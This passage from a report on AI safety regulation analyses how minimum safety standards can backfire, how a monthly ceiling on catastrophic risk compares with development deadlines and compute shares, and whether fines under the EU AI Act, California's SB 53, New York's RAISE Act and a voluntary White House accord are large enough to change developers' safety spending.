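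Minimum standards can backfire, though they seem less likely to, since a developer can always do more than the law requires. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that this can happen when two companies build a product in turn. The first develops a general-purpose model and decides how much to invest in its performance and safety. The second, a specialist such as a medical software company, then improves the model further, and the two share the revenue.

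This simplified version includes only safety. Each unit of safety in the finished product earns the companies $2 million, which they split equally. A company that adds x units pays $(x²/20) million, so each unit costs more than the last.

| Minimum standard | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Total safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 20 | $15 million | $15 million |
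| 18 for the finished product | 0 | 18 | 18 | $18 million | $1.8 million |
| 20 for the developer | 20 | 10 | 30 | $10 million | $25 million |
| 20 for the developer and 40 for the finished product | 20 | 20 | 40 | $20 million | $20 million |

In the second row, the developer knows that the specialist must reach 18 units whatever happens, so it stops investing in safety and leaves the specialist to provide all of it. The standard therefore lowers total safety from 20 units to 18. If the standard were below 15, the developer would lose too much revenue by doing this, so total safety would stay at 20.

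Laufer and colleagues prove that some standard backfires in a broad class of such games. The class consists of games with quadratic costs where both companies would invest in performance and safety without regulation. A standard never backfires when it applies only to the general developer. Well-chosen standards for both companies can also raise both companies' profits, as in the last row, because each company wants the other to invest more and can count on it to do so when the law requires it.

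There is no such effect in Tsoy's model of an AI provider and its customers, because the customers already make up for whatever safety work the provider leaves out. A standard below the level they would reach anyway doesn't let the provider leave them any more of the work. The provider's fee also falls when it leaves more to its customers, whereas the revenue shares in the example are fixed. To judge which model fits an industry, regulators could look at how its contracts divide the cost of extra safety work.

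Regulation meant to reduce catastrophic risk should apply directly to the developer of the general-purpose model. A hospital software company can test whether the model gives bad medical advice, but it can't protect the model's weights or contain the developer's internal tests, so a standard for hospital software would do little about those dangers.

### A ceiling on monthly risk

The AI Futures Project has proposed capping the risk itself, for example by allowing each leading company at most a 1% chance per month of causing an existential catastrophe. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator could promise both such a ceiling and that no stage of development would arrive more than a year late. This deadline represents how long a foreign rival would need to catch up. Unlike in the pacing games, the rival doesn't react to the leader.

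Whether both promises are possible depends on how much protection safety research produces. Gan again uses the AI Futures Project's scenario, with 18 months of development at full speed and a 75% chance of catastrophe. The minimum requirement follows in four steps:

1. Without safety research, the final model's monthly hazard (the rate at which catastrophe would strike) is about 57 times the ceiling. Research must halve it about 5.8 times.
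2. If all of a developer's computing power goes to safety, one halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months.
3. The developer has 30 months, made up of the original 18 and the year of permitted delay.
4. Both promises are therefore impossible if safety research is less than 17.2/30, or 57%, as productive as the scenario assumes.

A developer also has to build the system, so Gan proposes a policy called learn-then-replay. For the first year, the developer uses all its computing power for safety research. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then repeat its original development path with 12.5% of that power instead of 50%, and use the rest for more safety research.

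| Lowest productivity the regulator can't rule out, relative to the scenario | Can it promise the ceiling and the deadline? |
|---|---|
| Below 57% | No |
| 57% to 69% | Unknown |
| 69% | Yes, by giving up 13% of the value of five years of services |
| 100% | Yes, by giving up 4.1% |

At 69%, the policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. These figures follow from judgments made in the scenario and are not estimates of the real risk. Gan derived the productivity of research from the AI Futures Project's view that a safety regime could lower the risk to 40%. If the starting risk is lower, as surveys of AI researchers suggest, Gan scales the ceiling down with it, and the productivity requirements stay the same.

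The 13% loss is also spread unevenly over the five years. Customers would receive nothing for 30 months, and the total looks small only because AI services are worth so much more by the end. A private company probably could not survive that long without revenue unless a government paid its bills.

The results depend heavily on safety knowledge staying useful. If half of it becomes obsolete as models improve, learn-then-replay works only if research is more productive than the scenario assumes. If research also becomes three times as productive by the end of the scenario, a year-long pause works best when it starts at about month nine rather than immediately. The later pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for an immediate one, but neither meets the scenario's ceiling.

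A monthly ceiling on hazard can still allow a high total risk. In the scenario, the ceiling for three companies together is 0.0492 a month. If the hazard stayed at that level for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%. A limit on total risk over the whole period would more closely match what people care about.

Gan also compares the ceiling with rules that set minimum shares of developers' computing power for safety and for customers, which is another form of Weitzman's comparison. A ceiling fixes the risk but not the delay to development, which in Gan's version would grow from 12 months to 25 if research were half as productive as assumed. The minimum shares fix the delay, but they would raise the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points if safety research achieved nothing, because the world would spend longer with dangerous systems and be no better protected.

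The main obstacle to the risk ceiling is enforcement. Outside assessors would have to distinguish a 1% monthly risk of catastrophe from a 2% risk, even though no such catastrophe has ever happened. In practice, they would judge test results and safety arguments instead. Rules about computing are easier to check, because inspectors can detect large clusters and distinguish training from serving customers. But inspectors would still struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so developers could relabel one as the other, as they could to claim tax credits.

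### Laws and agreements in late 2026

The main rules in force or signed by October 2026 mostly require developers to assess risks, disclose precautions or accept audits, with fines for failing to do so. None sets a ceiling on catastrophic risk. The running example gives a rough test of whether a fine is large enough. The developer, with $100 billion in assets and an α of 1.05, would choose to spend $36 million. Spending the $100 million that is best for society would leave it about $20 million a year worse off, even after counting the reduction in its own losses. A fine for spending less would have to cost it more than that on average.

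The European Union's AI Act could pass this test. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks and to protect their models against intruders. Article 101 lets the European Commission fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.2 billion, so even a 2% yearly chance of the full fine would be enough. The Commission can also act before an accident, while the company still has money to lose. But the fine would change how much developers spend on preventing extreme losses only if officials demanded strong containment and security, rather than mainly checking documents.

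California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are aimed at catastrophes, but their fines are too small to motivate much more spending on safety. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The RAISE Act fines developers up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). A developer that only compared costs would pay a few such fines rather than spend another $64 million on safety, and under SB 53 it could also write a plan that requires little. Disclosure may matter more than the fines, because victims could use a developer's broken public promise in court, and breaking it could embarrass the company in front of its staff.

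Illinois and California have also turned to audits. An audit can affect the risk of extreme losses if the auditor tests whether containment holds in a simulated severe accident and failing has serious consequences. Checking that a company followed its own procedures would mostly improve routine safety. Like an insurer's inspectors, auditors would also have to examine systems that the developer doesn't monitor.

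The White House accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Because the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, companies face no fine for breaking it. It could still raise spending on preventing rare, very large losses if a board committee asked about accidents that management had ignored, or if an auditor published its findings. But a company that signed mainly to avoid stricter laws could meet the accord's terms with the routine safety work it was already doing.
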